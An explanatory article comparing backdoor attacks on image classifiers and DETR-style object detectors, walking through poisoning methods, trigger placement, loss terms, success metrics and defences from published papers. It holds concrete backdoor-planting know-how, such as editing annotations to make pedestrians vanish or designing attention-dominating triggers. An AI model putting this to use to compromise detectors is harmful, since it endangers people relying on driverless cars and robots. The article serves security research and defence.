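# Backdoor attacks on DETR-style object detectors: what carries over from image classifiers, and why triggers are usually visible

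## What is a backdoor, and how does a DETR-style detector find objects?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or object that an attacker chose in advance. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Most research on backdoors in computer vision concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. An object detector has a harder job, because it must list the objects in a picture and draw a box round each. Driverless cars and robots use detectors to find what is in front of them. In 2020, DETR (short for "detection transformer") started an influential family of detectors that is named after it. These detectors use the transformer, a network design first built for machine translation.

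Transformers that classify images can carry backdoors too. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor that a small, barely visible patch activates from almost anywhere in the image, and suggests that its methods might carry over to DETR-style detectors. Most published attacks on detectors, however, use clearly visible triggers. Whether PASTA's methods carry over depends on how each kind of model turns pixels into predictions and on how much of the training the attacker controls.

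### The sticker on the stop sign

The standard demonstration of a backdoor is a sticker on a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, with each sign boxed and labelled. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The image was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the experiment. They then trained a network on the original and altered photographs together, without changing its architecture.

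A network trained without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly on average. The backdoored networks scored 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower), so a buyer who tested one on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to reject it. A careful buyer might have noticed a problem with the bomb network, though, because its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. When stop signs carried the trigger sticker, the three networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of them, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

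This training is ordinary. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels, added up over all training pictures. With a poisoned training set, the sum has two parts, one over clean pictures with true labels and one over triggered pictures with the attacker's labels, and a large network can fit both. In a variant where the sticker led to a random wrong label, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. Those neurons remained after the network was retrained for a new task, recognizing Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the sticker, while a network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, lost only 2.5 points to the sticker.

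These experiments used Faster R-CNN, a convolutional object detector, so the most famous early backdoor was already in a detector. But the attack changed only a sign's predicted class, not its bounding box, and the experiments used the same scores one would use for a classifier.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the probability that an input with the trigger gets the attacker's target label. For detectors, it broadens the definition to the share of triggered inputs on which the desired misbehaviour occurs, which leaves researchers some freedom in what to count. It also distinguishes attacks that change labels, as BadNets did, from "clean-label" attacks, which alter only the pixels and leave every poisoned picture with its correct label.

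### Who could plant a backdoor

Backdoor attacks differ in what the attacker is assumed to control. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only training images or their annotations, and someone else unknowingly trains the model on them. A labelling contractor could do this, as could someone whose pictures end up in a dataset gathered from the web. Training control is a stronger assumption, in which the attacker runs the training and can therefore add terms to the loss or adjust the trigger and the weights together.

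Gu and colleagues described two ways an attacker could gain control of training. In the first, a user without enough computing power sends a network design to an outside firm and gets trained weights back. The user checks the model's accuracy on a private set of images and accepts it if it passes. In the second, the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. In both cases, the attacker may change the training in any way, or even set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues mostly just poisoned the training data, although in some experiments on handwritten digits they also had to change training parameters to make the poisoned training converge.

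Both routes are ordinary practice for detectors. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), an attack on DETR by the group that made PASTA, says that users outsource training or fine-tune models from the internet because training is expensive. Facebook's original DETR has about 556,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Those downloads are not evidence of tampering, but each one requires trusting whoever uploaded the weights. An attacker may also skip training and edit the weights of a finished model. Abbasi and colleagues treat this route separately because it may leave no trace in the training data.

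This difference determines which attacks an attacker can use. PASTA alternates between searching for a trigger and searching for model weights, so it requires control over training. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset can't run it, because they can't add a term to the training loss.

### Tokens and self-attention

Convolutional networks, the older standard in vision, slide small filters over the image, so each early computation covers only a small neighbourhood of pixels. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced for classification, starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives

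N = HW / P²

patches. In the experiments behind PASTA the image measures 224 pixels a side and a patch 16, so there are 14 patches across and 14 down, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix, and the resulting vector is the patch's token. To every token it adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place, because the later layers would otherwise treat the tokens as an unordered heap. One extra token, which belongs to no patch, joins the 196. The model computes the final label from it.

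A 16 by 16 pixel trigger that lines up with this grid fills exactly one token and leaves the other 195 unchanged. If the trigger is shifted eight pixels right and eight down, a quarter of it falls in each of four tokens. An attacker who edits image files can choose the alignment, and PASTA's triggers match the patch size for this reason. An attacker who holds a printed card up to a camera can't choose it.

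Self-attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information. From each token the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, using three learned matrices. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one:

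weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The new content of token i is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices.

If the weights were equal, each of the 197 tokens would supply about half a per cent of every update, but training can make them very unequal. A trigger token whose key fits the classification token's query could supply most of that token's update. The distance between trigger and object enters the formula only through the position embeddings' contribution to queries and keys. This is the main reason to expect a trigger to behave differently in a transformer than in a convolutional network. A trigger still may not work equally well everywhere, because the same patch has a different position embedding in each place, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the model has to learn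 all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

### From image to boxes in DETR

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which begins with a convolutional network, the backbone, that shrinks the image to a coarse grid of feature cells. The usual stride is 32, meaning one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels. Each cell holds a long vector of features that the backbone extracted from around that location. A small layer then shortens the vectors, and the transformer uses these cells as its tokens instead of patches cut from the image.

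The first half of the transformer, the encoder, applies self-attention to all cells, with position encodings, so that each cell's vector reflects the rest of the scene. The second half, the decoder, uses a fixed number of object queries, 100 in the original model. An object query is a learned vector that serves as a slot for one possible object (it is only loosely related to the query vectors inside attention). The 100 vectors are the same for every image. In each decoder layer, the object queries first exchange information by self-attention, then gather information from the encoder's cells by cross-attention, which uses the same formula but takes keys and values from the cells.

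At the end, a small network converts each object query into a box and a probability for each class, one of which is "no object". It gives the box as the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width, all as fractions of the image size. For an image with three dogs, a detector with 100 queries should produce three boxes labelled "dog" and label the other 97 queries "no object".

Older detectors produce many overlapping boxes for one object and delete the extras with a hand-written rule called non-maximum suppression. DETR does not need this rule because its object queries exchange information and can learn not to predict the same object more than once.

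The attention maps that Carion and colleagues published suggest that the encoder separates one animal from the next before the decoder runs, and that decoder attention is fairly local, falling mostly on an object's extremities, such as heads and legs. A trigger far from the object it is meant to affect would presumably have to act through the encoder.

Triggers align less neatly with tokens in a DETR-style detector than in a vision transformer. DETOUR's experiments use images of 640 by 640 pixels, which a stride of 32 divides into 20 × 20 = 400 cells. One of the triggers in those experiments is 50 pixels wide. It takes up about 0.6% of the image, close to the 0.5% that one patch takes up in the classifier, but it is too large to fit in a single cell. In the top left corner of the image, it covers one cell completely and three in part. Elsewhere it touches four, six or nine cells, depending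 on where its edges fall.

A cell also depends on pixels outside its own 32 by 32 patch. Its receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows with every convolution. In ResNet-18, the backbone used in *DETOUR*, the filter sizes and strides give each cell of the last layer a receptive field 435 pixels wide, and the fields of neighbouring cells overlap almost entirely. The trigger can therefore affect many cells before the encoder mixes information between them, and its effect on those cells changes with its exact position. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues give this as one reason why a backdoored detector has trouble learning a stable representation of the trigger.

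### How good is a box?

A predicted box almost never matches the annotated one exactly, so researchers measure how closely the two overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With an offset of 50 pixels, it drops to 0.33.

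Mean average precision (mAP) uses IoU to score a detector over a whole test set. For one class, say "dog", all predicted dog boxes are ranked by the detector's confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated dog reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that dog. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all annotated dogs found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. On COCO, the most common detection benchmark, the main score also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and papers often just call it "AP".

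The original DETR scored 42.0 on COCO, level with a well-tuned Faster R-CNN of the same size. At the lenient threshold of 0.5, it scored 62.4, so many of its boxes were on the right object but didn't fit it closely. In a comparison that used shorter training runs, removing the encoder lowered the score by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. DETR was weak on small objects, as expected given that an object 20 pixels wide occupies less than one cell.

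Mean average precision (mAP) on clean images measures how well a detector does its normal job, as clean accuracy did for the classifiers in BadNets. A detector with a backdoor can still have a high mAP because none of the test images contains the trigger.

### Matching and the loss

Before it can compute a loss, DETR's training procedure must decide which prediction to compare with which annotated object. A classifier does not need this step because it makes one prediction and each image has one label. DETR makes 100 predictions in no particular order, and the annotation might list three objects.

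It does so by bipartite matching, a one-to-one assignment between predictions and annotated objects. For each possible pair it computes a cost:

matching cost = −p(class) + box loss

Here p(class) is the object query's predicted probability for the object's true class. The box loss is a weighted sum of the difference between the four box coordinates and a generalised form of IoU that still shows which way to move the predicted box when the boxes do not overlap. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. Each query can be matched to at most one object, so with 100 object queries and three objects there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 possible assignments.

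Suppose one of the objects is a dog. Object query 17 gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, but its box is poor, with a box loss of 0.8, so its cost is −0.1. Object query 42 gives "dog" a probability of only 0.6 but has a box loss of 0.2, so its cost is −0.4. If neither query is a better match for another object, the matching assigns the dog to query 42 and leaves query 17 unmatched, despite its higher probability for "dog".

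Once the matching is fixed, the loss for the image is a sum over all 100 object queries:

- for a query with a partner, −log p(class) + box loss;
- for a query without one, −log p("no object"), divided by 10.

Training thus makes three object queries predict their objects with higher probability and better boxes, and pushes the remaining 97 toward "no object". Query 17 is among the 97, and if it gave "no object" a probability of 0.05, the loss pushes strongly against the probability it gave to "dog". Carion and colleagues divide the "no object" terms by 10 because empty slots far outnumber full ones. Even so, these terms have a combined weight of 9.7, against 3 for the classes of the real objects.

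The number of annotated objects determines how many queries are matched to an object, and the model's predictions help determine which ones. If an attacker deletes one of the three boxes from the annotation file, the unchanged training code will push 98 queries towards "no object" instead of 97, normally including the query that had correctly detected the deleted object. An attacker can therefore train a detector to miss objects without access to the loss.

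### Deformable DETR, DINO and the detectors in use today

The first DETR needed 500 passes through the training data. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) traced the slowness to attention, which starts out spread almost evenly over all cells and takes a long time to become selective. In the new model, each token attends only to a few points around a reference position, and the network learns where to place them. This reduces computation enough to allow finer grids, so the model uses four at once, at strides from 8 to 64. It also has 300 object queries. After 50 passes it reached 43.8 AP overall and 26.4 on small objects, compared with DETR's 20.5 on small objects.

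The change also matters for triggers, so a result for DETR need not hold for Deformable DETR, or the reverse. In Deformable DETR, a 640-pixel image yields 8,500 tokens instead of 400, and a 50-pixel trigger in the corner touches 70 of them, 49 on the finest grid. A single DETR encoder layer connects the trigger's cells with every other cell, but a Deformable DETR token samples just 128 points per layer by default. It receives information from the trigger only if one of those points lands on or next to a cell that the trigger has changed, though later layers can pass the information on.

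*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the sampled attention and mainly changes how object queries start and learn. Each query's starting position comes from the encoder's highest-scoring cells, so it depends on the image. During training, the decoder also receives extra queries made by adding random errors to annotated boxes. It must recover the true box when the error is small and output "no object" when it is larger, which teaches the model to reject near misses. DINO uses 900 object queries, so for an image with three objects, matching leaves 897 of them without an object. A large version reached 63.3 AP on COCO's test set and was the first detector of this kind to lead that ranking.

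Since then, work has focused largely on speed. RT-DETR (2024) reorganised the encoder and, according to *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, was the first DETR-style detector to run in real time. The survey also describes a DETR system that uses a small camera and a phone app to warn its user of obstacles. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) describes RT-DETR as comparable in running time to recent models of YOLO, the most popular line of fast convolutional detectors. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), which presents the newest YOLO, lists D-FINE, DEIM and its successor DEIMv2, LW-DETR and RF-DETR among current real-time transformer detectors.

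The company Roboflow developed RF-DETR using an automated search over network designs to find good trade-offs between speed and accuracy (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025, *RF-DETR*). The paper's 2026 conference version reports 48.0 AP for the smallest model, 5.3 points above the smallest D-FINE at similar speed, and more than 60 AP for the largest. Roboflow's own comparison page, *RF-DETR vs YOLO26*, lists the largest model at 59.9 AP, still the highest of the 60 detectors on its leaderboard.

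RF-DETR's backbone is DINOv2, a pre-trained vision transformer unrelated to the DINO detector despite the similar name. RF-DETR therefore splits the image into patches and applies self-attention from the first layer, like the classifiers that PASTA attacked, instead of using overlapping convolutional windows like the original DETR.

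## What changes when the target is a detector instead of a classifier?

To plant a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker can add a trigger to some training images and change their labels. In a detector's training data, each image's annotation lists a class and a box for every object. The attacker can change a class, distort a box, or add or delete an entry, for one object or for all of them.

Take a street scene of 640 by 640 pixels with a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign. If each box is written as its left, top, right and bottom edges, the correct annotation is:

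- person (100, 200, 160, 380)
- car (300, 220, 520, 360)
- stop sign (560, 80, 610, 130)

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, defined four attacks on such a list, and later researchers have mostly kept their categories. With "person" as the attacker's chosen class, the attacks change the street scene as follows:

| Attack | Position of the trigger | Change to the annotation |
|---|---|---|
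| Regional misclassification | On the car | The car's line becomes "person (300, 220, 520, 360)" |
| Global misclassification | In the top left corner of the image | All three lines get the class "person" and keep their boxes |
| Disappearance | On the pedestrian | The pedestrian's line goes |
| Generation | On empty road, centred at (400, 450) | A fourth line appears: "person (385, 420, 415, 480)" |

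A driverless car might brake hard for a pedestrian who isn't there (last row) or fail to brake for one the detector misses (second-to-last row).

In a DETR-style detector, these edits work through bipartite matching. Deleting a line leaves one more object query unmatched, so that query is trained to predict "no object". Adding a line matches a query to a piece of empty road and trains it to predict a person there. Changing a class leaves the number of matched queries the same. The query that detected the car will usually still be matched to it, because its box fits best, but the loss now trains it to predict "person".

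Researchers also distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks, but they define the terms differently. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues list six goals: targeted and untargeted versions of misclassification, disappearance and generation. Their targeted disappearance removes every object of one class, and their untargeted disappearance removes every object in the image. Others call an attack untargeted if it removes only the object that carries the trigger, whatever its class. For untargeted misclassification, *DETOUR* moves every object to the next class in the dataset's list rather than to a random one. With PASCAL VOC's alphabetical list of 20 classes, a car becomes a cat and a person becomes a potted plant.

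In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) count K² − K + 4 possible attack goals for a detector with K classes, which is 384 for the 20 classes of VOC and 6,324 for the 80 classes of COCO. Most of these goals turn one particular class into another. An attacker targeting a 20-class classifier has only 20 target labels to choose from. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that a defence for detectors has to handle several distinct kinds of failure, while a defence for classifiers usually faces only wrong labels. Some attacks affect more than single objects, such as the insertion attack in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which fills the entire scene with false detections.

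### BadDet's four attacks

Chan and colleagues assumed the attacker could only poison the training data. They tested two convolutional detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on VOC and COCO. The trigger was a small chessboard pattern blended into 10% to 30% of the training images, depending on the attack. A new or relabelled box counted as a success if its confidence and its IoU with the intended box were both above 0.5. An object counted as vanished if its confidence fell below 0.5. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

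| Attack | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Disappearance | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

Generation is the easiest attack because the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like, as it would learn a new kind of object. Disappearance is harder because the trigger has to make the detector miss an object that is still in plain view. When Chan and colleagues put the same triggers on pictures for a clean detector, fewer than 5% of the objects vanished, so the attack does not work by covering the object. Disappearance also needs many training examples of the target class. When they switched that class from "person" to "sheep", which is much rarer in VOC, the success rate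 on Faster R-CNN fell from 67.3% to 37.2%, while the other three attacks worked about as well as before.

In global misclassification, one trigger in the corner must change the predicted class of objects all over the image, including distant ones. This attack did worse than regional misclassification in three of the four pairings and equally well in the fourth. Neither detector has a transformer, so these results don't show how well a distant trigger would work with self-attention.

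Chan and colleagues then took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and retrained them on clean VOC images, as a user who downloads a model might. On Faster R-CNN, the generation attack still worked 93.8% of the time and the disappearance attack 63.0%, but regional misclassification dropped to 18.1% and global misclassification to 13.9%. They suggest that misclassification depends on what the detector has learned about the original class, and that retraining changes this. The "tv" class in VOC, for example, includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO's covers only televisions. After retraining, the trigger made the detector label 38% of cars as persons, but only 5% of televisions.

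### Making any object vanish

BadDet's disappearance attack works on one class, which the attacker must choose before training. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make a trigger that would hide any object. In 5% of the training samples, they put a white patch on randomly chosen objects, covering 1% of each object's box, and set the width and height of those boxes to zero in the annotation. In the street scene, the pedestrian's line would keep its class and its centre, (130, 290), but the box would shrink to a point.

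They tested three detectors on COCO and measured success by how far mAP fell when every object in the test images carried the patch. The first column of the table shows that the patch lowers a clean detector's mAP only slightly, so the drop in the second column comes from the backdoor. On clean images, the backdoored detectors scored within one mAP point of the clean ones.

| Detector | Clean detector, triggered images | Backdoored detector, triggered images | Backdoored detector, clean images |
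|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.2 | 10.6 | 36.9 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 35.7 | 7.7 | 39.0 |
| TOOD | 39.2 | 13.5 | 41.1 |

Luo and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The backdoored Sparse R-CNN missed the objects with the patch in the examples they show, but they report no success rate for this test.

Setting a box to zero size does not delete it, although the attack is described as removing boxes. In a DETR-style detector, an annotation with a zero-size box still counts as an object. Matching assigns a query to it, and the loss trains that query to predict a person in a box with no area instead of "no object".

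### Correct annotations, altered images

Both of these attacks leave an annotation that contradicts the picture. Luo and colleagues argue that nobody would notice, because annotators often miss objects, especially in crowded images. But Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, argue that an inspector can notice by comparing the number of objects in the picture with the number of lines in the annotation file. Their attack leaves every annotation unchanged and correct.

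For disappearance, the attacker scatters small patches of coloured noise over the background of the training images. In the street scene, the patches would go on the road and the sky, and the three annotation lines would stay the same. The detector learns that the patch means background, so when someone later puts it on a pedestrian, the detector treats that part of the image as background too. For generation, the attacker puts the patch on every object of one class (hair dryers in the paper's tests), and the detector learns that the patch means "hair dryer". An inspector would find nothing wrong in the annotation file, though the patches are visible in the images.

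They tested four detectors on COCO, including DETR.

| Detector | Disappearance (% success) | Generation (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 93.5 | 99.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 85.9 | 96.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.0 | 91.9 |
| DETR | 50.7 | 94.2 |

The researchers attacked only objects that the same model had detected correctly without the trigger and that were at least five times as wide and five times as high as the patch. The patch made a clean DETR miss just 1.6% of these objects.

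DETR resisted the disappearance attack more than the other three detectors did. Cheng and colleagues altered 10% of the training images for the two YOLO models and all of them for DETR, yet only half of the marked objects vanished on DETR. The way DETR learns "no object" may be part of the reason. In YOLO, each grid cell makes predictions for its own part of the image, so a cell that contains only background and a patch learns directly to report nothing. DETR's queries are not tied to fixed places, and most of them learn "no object" whether or not the patch is there, so the patch gives them little new to learn. The generation attack avoids this problem because the patch sits on an object that a query must find, and it worked almost as well on DETR as on the other detectors.

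### Two labels on one object

Most of these success rates come from the people who designed the attacks. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, re-ran several of the attacks under common rules and found that some of the usual measurements are misleading. (They also propose an attack of their own, which adds a term to the training loss.)

Dunnett and colleagues object to ASR for misclassification mainly because a detector can report two classes for one object. If the attacker wants a stop sign to become a speed-limit sign, ASR measures whether the detector reports a speed-limit sign in the right place, but not whether it still reports the stop sign. They therefore add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class.

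Suppose a test has ten stop signs, each with a trigger. The detector reports a speed-limit sign on all ten, with a confidence of 0.92. On nine of them it also reports a stop sign, with a confidence of 0.85, in almost the same box. Then

ASR = 10/10 = 100%

TDR = 9/10 = 90%

This attack has a perfect ASR, but a camera system would receive 19 boxes for ten signs, and its response would depend on its rules. If it kept only the most confident box in each place, it would read ten speed-limit signs, and the attack would succeed. If it stopped for any stop sign with a confidence above 0.5, it would stop at nine of the ten. It could also raise an alarm when two boxes in the same place disagreed, since a road sign is rarely two signs at once. With an ASR of 100% and a TDR of 0%, none of these rules would help.

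The example is close to a real result. On photographs of traffic signs, BadDet's regional misclassification attack reached an ASR of 95.7% and a TDR of 85.7% on Faster R-CNN. Both rates are percentages of the same set of signs, so at least 95.7 + 85.7 − 100 = 81.4% of the signs must have had both labels. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each test, calculated from the unrounded rates.

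| Test of BadDet's regional misclassification | ASR (%) | TDR (%) | Both labels, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS (a convolutional detector) | 99.5 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 99.5 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| COCO, DINO | 99.3 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Traffic signs, FCOS | 93.3 | 34.5 | 27.7 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 85.7 | 81.5 |
| Traffic signs, DINO | 94.1 | 5.8 | 0 |

Dunnett and colleagues attribute DINO's low TDR on traffic signs to its one-to-one matching. Faster R-CNN and FCOS train several overlapping predictions on each object, so the training signal to drop the old class is divided among them. DINO trains one prediction per object, which receives the whole signal. But matching can't fully explain the result, because DINO kept the correct label more often than Faster R-CNN did on COCO. DINO also scores each class separately, so even a single query can have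 high scores for both "stop sign" and "speed limit".

The criticism is slightly unfair to BadDet. Chan and colleagues did check for leftover correct labels by scoring the triggered images against their original annotations. For regional misclassification on Faster R-CNN, mAP was 29.1 on VOC and 5.3 on COCO, compared with 67.2 and 36.1 on clean images. The drop suggests that many correct labels had disappeared, or at least lost confidence, but it doesn't show how many objects still had one.

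### What counts as one success

Dunnett and colleagues count each triggered object separately, while Liu and colleagues define success per image in *DETOUR*. This choice can change the result a great deal. Under the per-image definition, a misclassification attack succeeds if at least one box is wrongly labelled, but a disappearance attack succeeds only if every targeted object in the image disappears.

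Suppose each image has eight objects and the trigger affects each object independently. If the trigger changes an object's class with a probability of 30%, the success rate is 30% per object, but at least one object changes class in 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of images. For disappearance, the rate per image is lower than the rate per object, because a trigger that hides each object with a probability of 90% hides all eight in only 0.9⁸ = 43% of images. The same paper elsewhere describes ASR as a percentage of objects, which makes its figures harder to compare with others.

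*CIS-BA* (2025), an attack tested on video, counts the frames in which the attack succeeds. It also reports a false trigger rate, the share of frames without a valid trigger in which the attack happens anyway. Most attack papers don't report this number, although a backdoor that activates by accident is more likely to be noticed.

### A low mAP with the objects still there

mAP is a doubtful measure of disappearance attacks. Luo and colleagues took a fall in mAP on triggered images as a sign that objects had vanished, but mAP also falls when the detector adds wrong boxes. Suppose it finds all ten dogs in a test set, but ranks nine more false "dog" boxes ahead of each correct one. Each time it reaches a correct box, only one in ten of the boxes so far is correct. The average precision for dogs is therefore 0.1, even though no dog has disappeared.

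Dunnett and colleagues saw something like this when they re-ran the attack. On Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images fell to 3.75, but only 44% of the triggered objects vanished. On FCOS, mAP fell to 4.89 and 29% of the objects vanished. The pictures showed duplicate boxes and small phantom boxes near the objects, which they think come from training on boxes of zero size. On DINO, the low mAP did reflect missed objects, since it fell to 0.19 and 98% of the objects vanished.

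### Trigger size and position

An attacker outside the laboratory can't fix the size of the trigger in the image, because a sticker looks smaller from further away. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with patches of a fixed size in pixels. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the patch to the object it was on, the success rate of the disappearance attack fell from 51% to 32% on DINO and from 62% to 38% on Faster R-CNN. Training with patches of random sizes raised the success rate on DINO to 80%, but lowered mAP on clean images to 38.5, compared with 50.4 for a DINO without the backdoor.

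In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues placed the trigger at random in both training and testing and got nearly the same results as with a fixed position: 88.3% instead of 88.2% for regional misclassification, and 67.8% instead of 67.3% for disappearance. Dunnett and colleagues overlook this test when they say that all earlier attacks were tested with the trigger in one fixed position. Position did matter in their own tests on traffic signs, but how much depended on the detector. They tried a variant of Luo and colleagues' attack, deleting the annotation lines instead of shrinking the boxes. When they moved the trigger from fixed to random positions on the sign, in both training and testing, the attack's success fell from 59% to 28% on FCOS and from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5, but only from 94% to 87% on DINO.

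Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone can't reliably make objects disappear, and that an attacker needs to control the training. Their results support this for the convolutional detectors, but the conclusion is too strong for DINO, the only DETR-style detector they tested. Deleting annotation lines hid 97% of triggered objects on COCO and 94% of traffic signs with the trigger in a fixed position, without any change to the loss. Shrinking the boxes to zero also worked on COCO, but hid only 28% of the traffic signs. Deleting lines did lower accuracy on clean images. DINO's mAP fell from 50.4 to 38.0 on COCO, which a buyer who knew the normal score would notice, and from 59.3 to 56.3 on traffic signs, which could be mistaken for an ordinary difference between training runs.

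## Which placement and loss methods work against transformer classifiers?

Triggers in earlier attacks on vision transformers worked almost every time, but they drew so much of the model's attention that a defender could find them. To address this, PASTA combines a rule for where to put the trigger in the training images with two extra terms in the training loss.

### Triggers that fill one patch

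In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters whether a trigger lines up with the patch grid. They pasted a white square of 16 by 16 pixels into ImageNet training photographs, either filling the top left patch or shifted eight pixels right and down so that it covered parts of four patches. They tried both placements on two vision transformers (DeiT) and two convolutional networks (ResNet).

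| Model | Square fills one patch (% success) | Square lies across four (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.3 | 91.1 |
| DeiT-S | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

Alignment helped on both transformers but not on either convolutional network. The gains were small, at 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 points on DeiT-S, and a misaligned square still worked more than 90% of the time.

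The kind of trigger mattered more. When Yuan and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into whole training images at 2% strength, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on the ResNets and 21% on the DeiTs. At 4% strength, the gap shrank to between five and eight points. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) also found that patch triggers were slightly more successful on transformers than on convolutional networks.

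*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) reported a similar advantage for triggers aligned with the patch grid. An ordinary square trigger succeeded 89.6% of the time in one position and 94.7% in another. A trigger cut into patch-sized pieces and placed on the patches with the most influence on the target class succeeded 99.9% of the time. The comparison changes both the trigger's shape and its position, so it doesn't show which change helped.

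Self-attention seems to be part of the reason. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) replaced the self-attention layers of a small vision transformer with layers that mix the patches in the same way for every image. The success rate of a BadNets-style patch fell from 69.0% to 54.4%. In the altered network, each position's share of the mix is fixed after training, so a trigger token can't increase its share. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%, so some of the drop in attack success may have another cause.

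Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured the average difference a trigger makes to each layer's activations, then added it to the activations of clean images to see whether the backdoor would fire. For fixed-pattern triggers, adding the difference to all tokens fired the backdoor from the first layers on. Adding it only to the classification token had little effect in early layers, then began to work over a span of two or three layers. The network apparently detects the trigger in the patches that contain it and passes the information to the classification token later.

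### Triggers that draw attention

An attacker who can compute a model's attention map can design a trigger to dominate it. *DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021) did this with an already trained transformer, without its training data. The attack adjusted the trigger's pixels to bring the attention map as close as possible to 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, then retrained a few neurons on unrelated pictures to connect the trigger with the target class. It succeeded about 91% of the time on average on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 and 2.4 points, respectively.

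A patch can attract attention without pushing the model toward any particular class, so Zheng and colleagues searched for their trigger with a loss that rewards both attention to the trigger and a high probability for the target class. After they changed 345 bits of the model in memory, it classified 99.64% of triggered ImageNet images as that class.

BadViT, the attack in *You Are Catching My Attention*, uses one patch and searches for the pattern that gets the most attention in every layer. The classifier learns this pattern easily. The attack succeeded 95% of the time with 0.2% of the training images poisoned, while a plain white square failed completely even with 1% poisoned.

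These triggers look like a patch of coloured mosaic and stand out in the attention map. Subramanya and colleagues covered the most-attended region of each image with a black square, which cut a backdoor's success rate on a vision transformer from 61.4% to 16.4%. This had no effect on ResNet-50, where the map did not highlight the trigger. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related sign, which is that a prominent patch makes nearly all of a layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) attend to the same spot.

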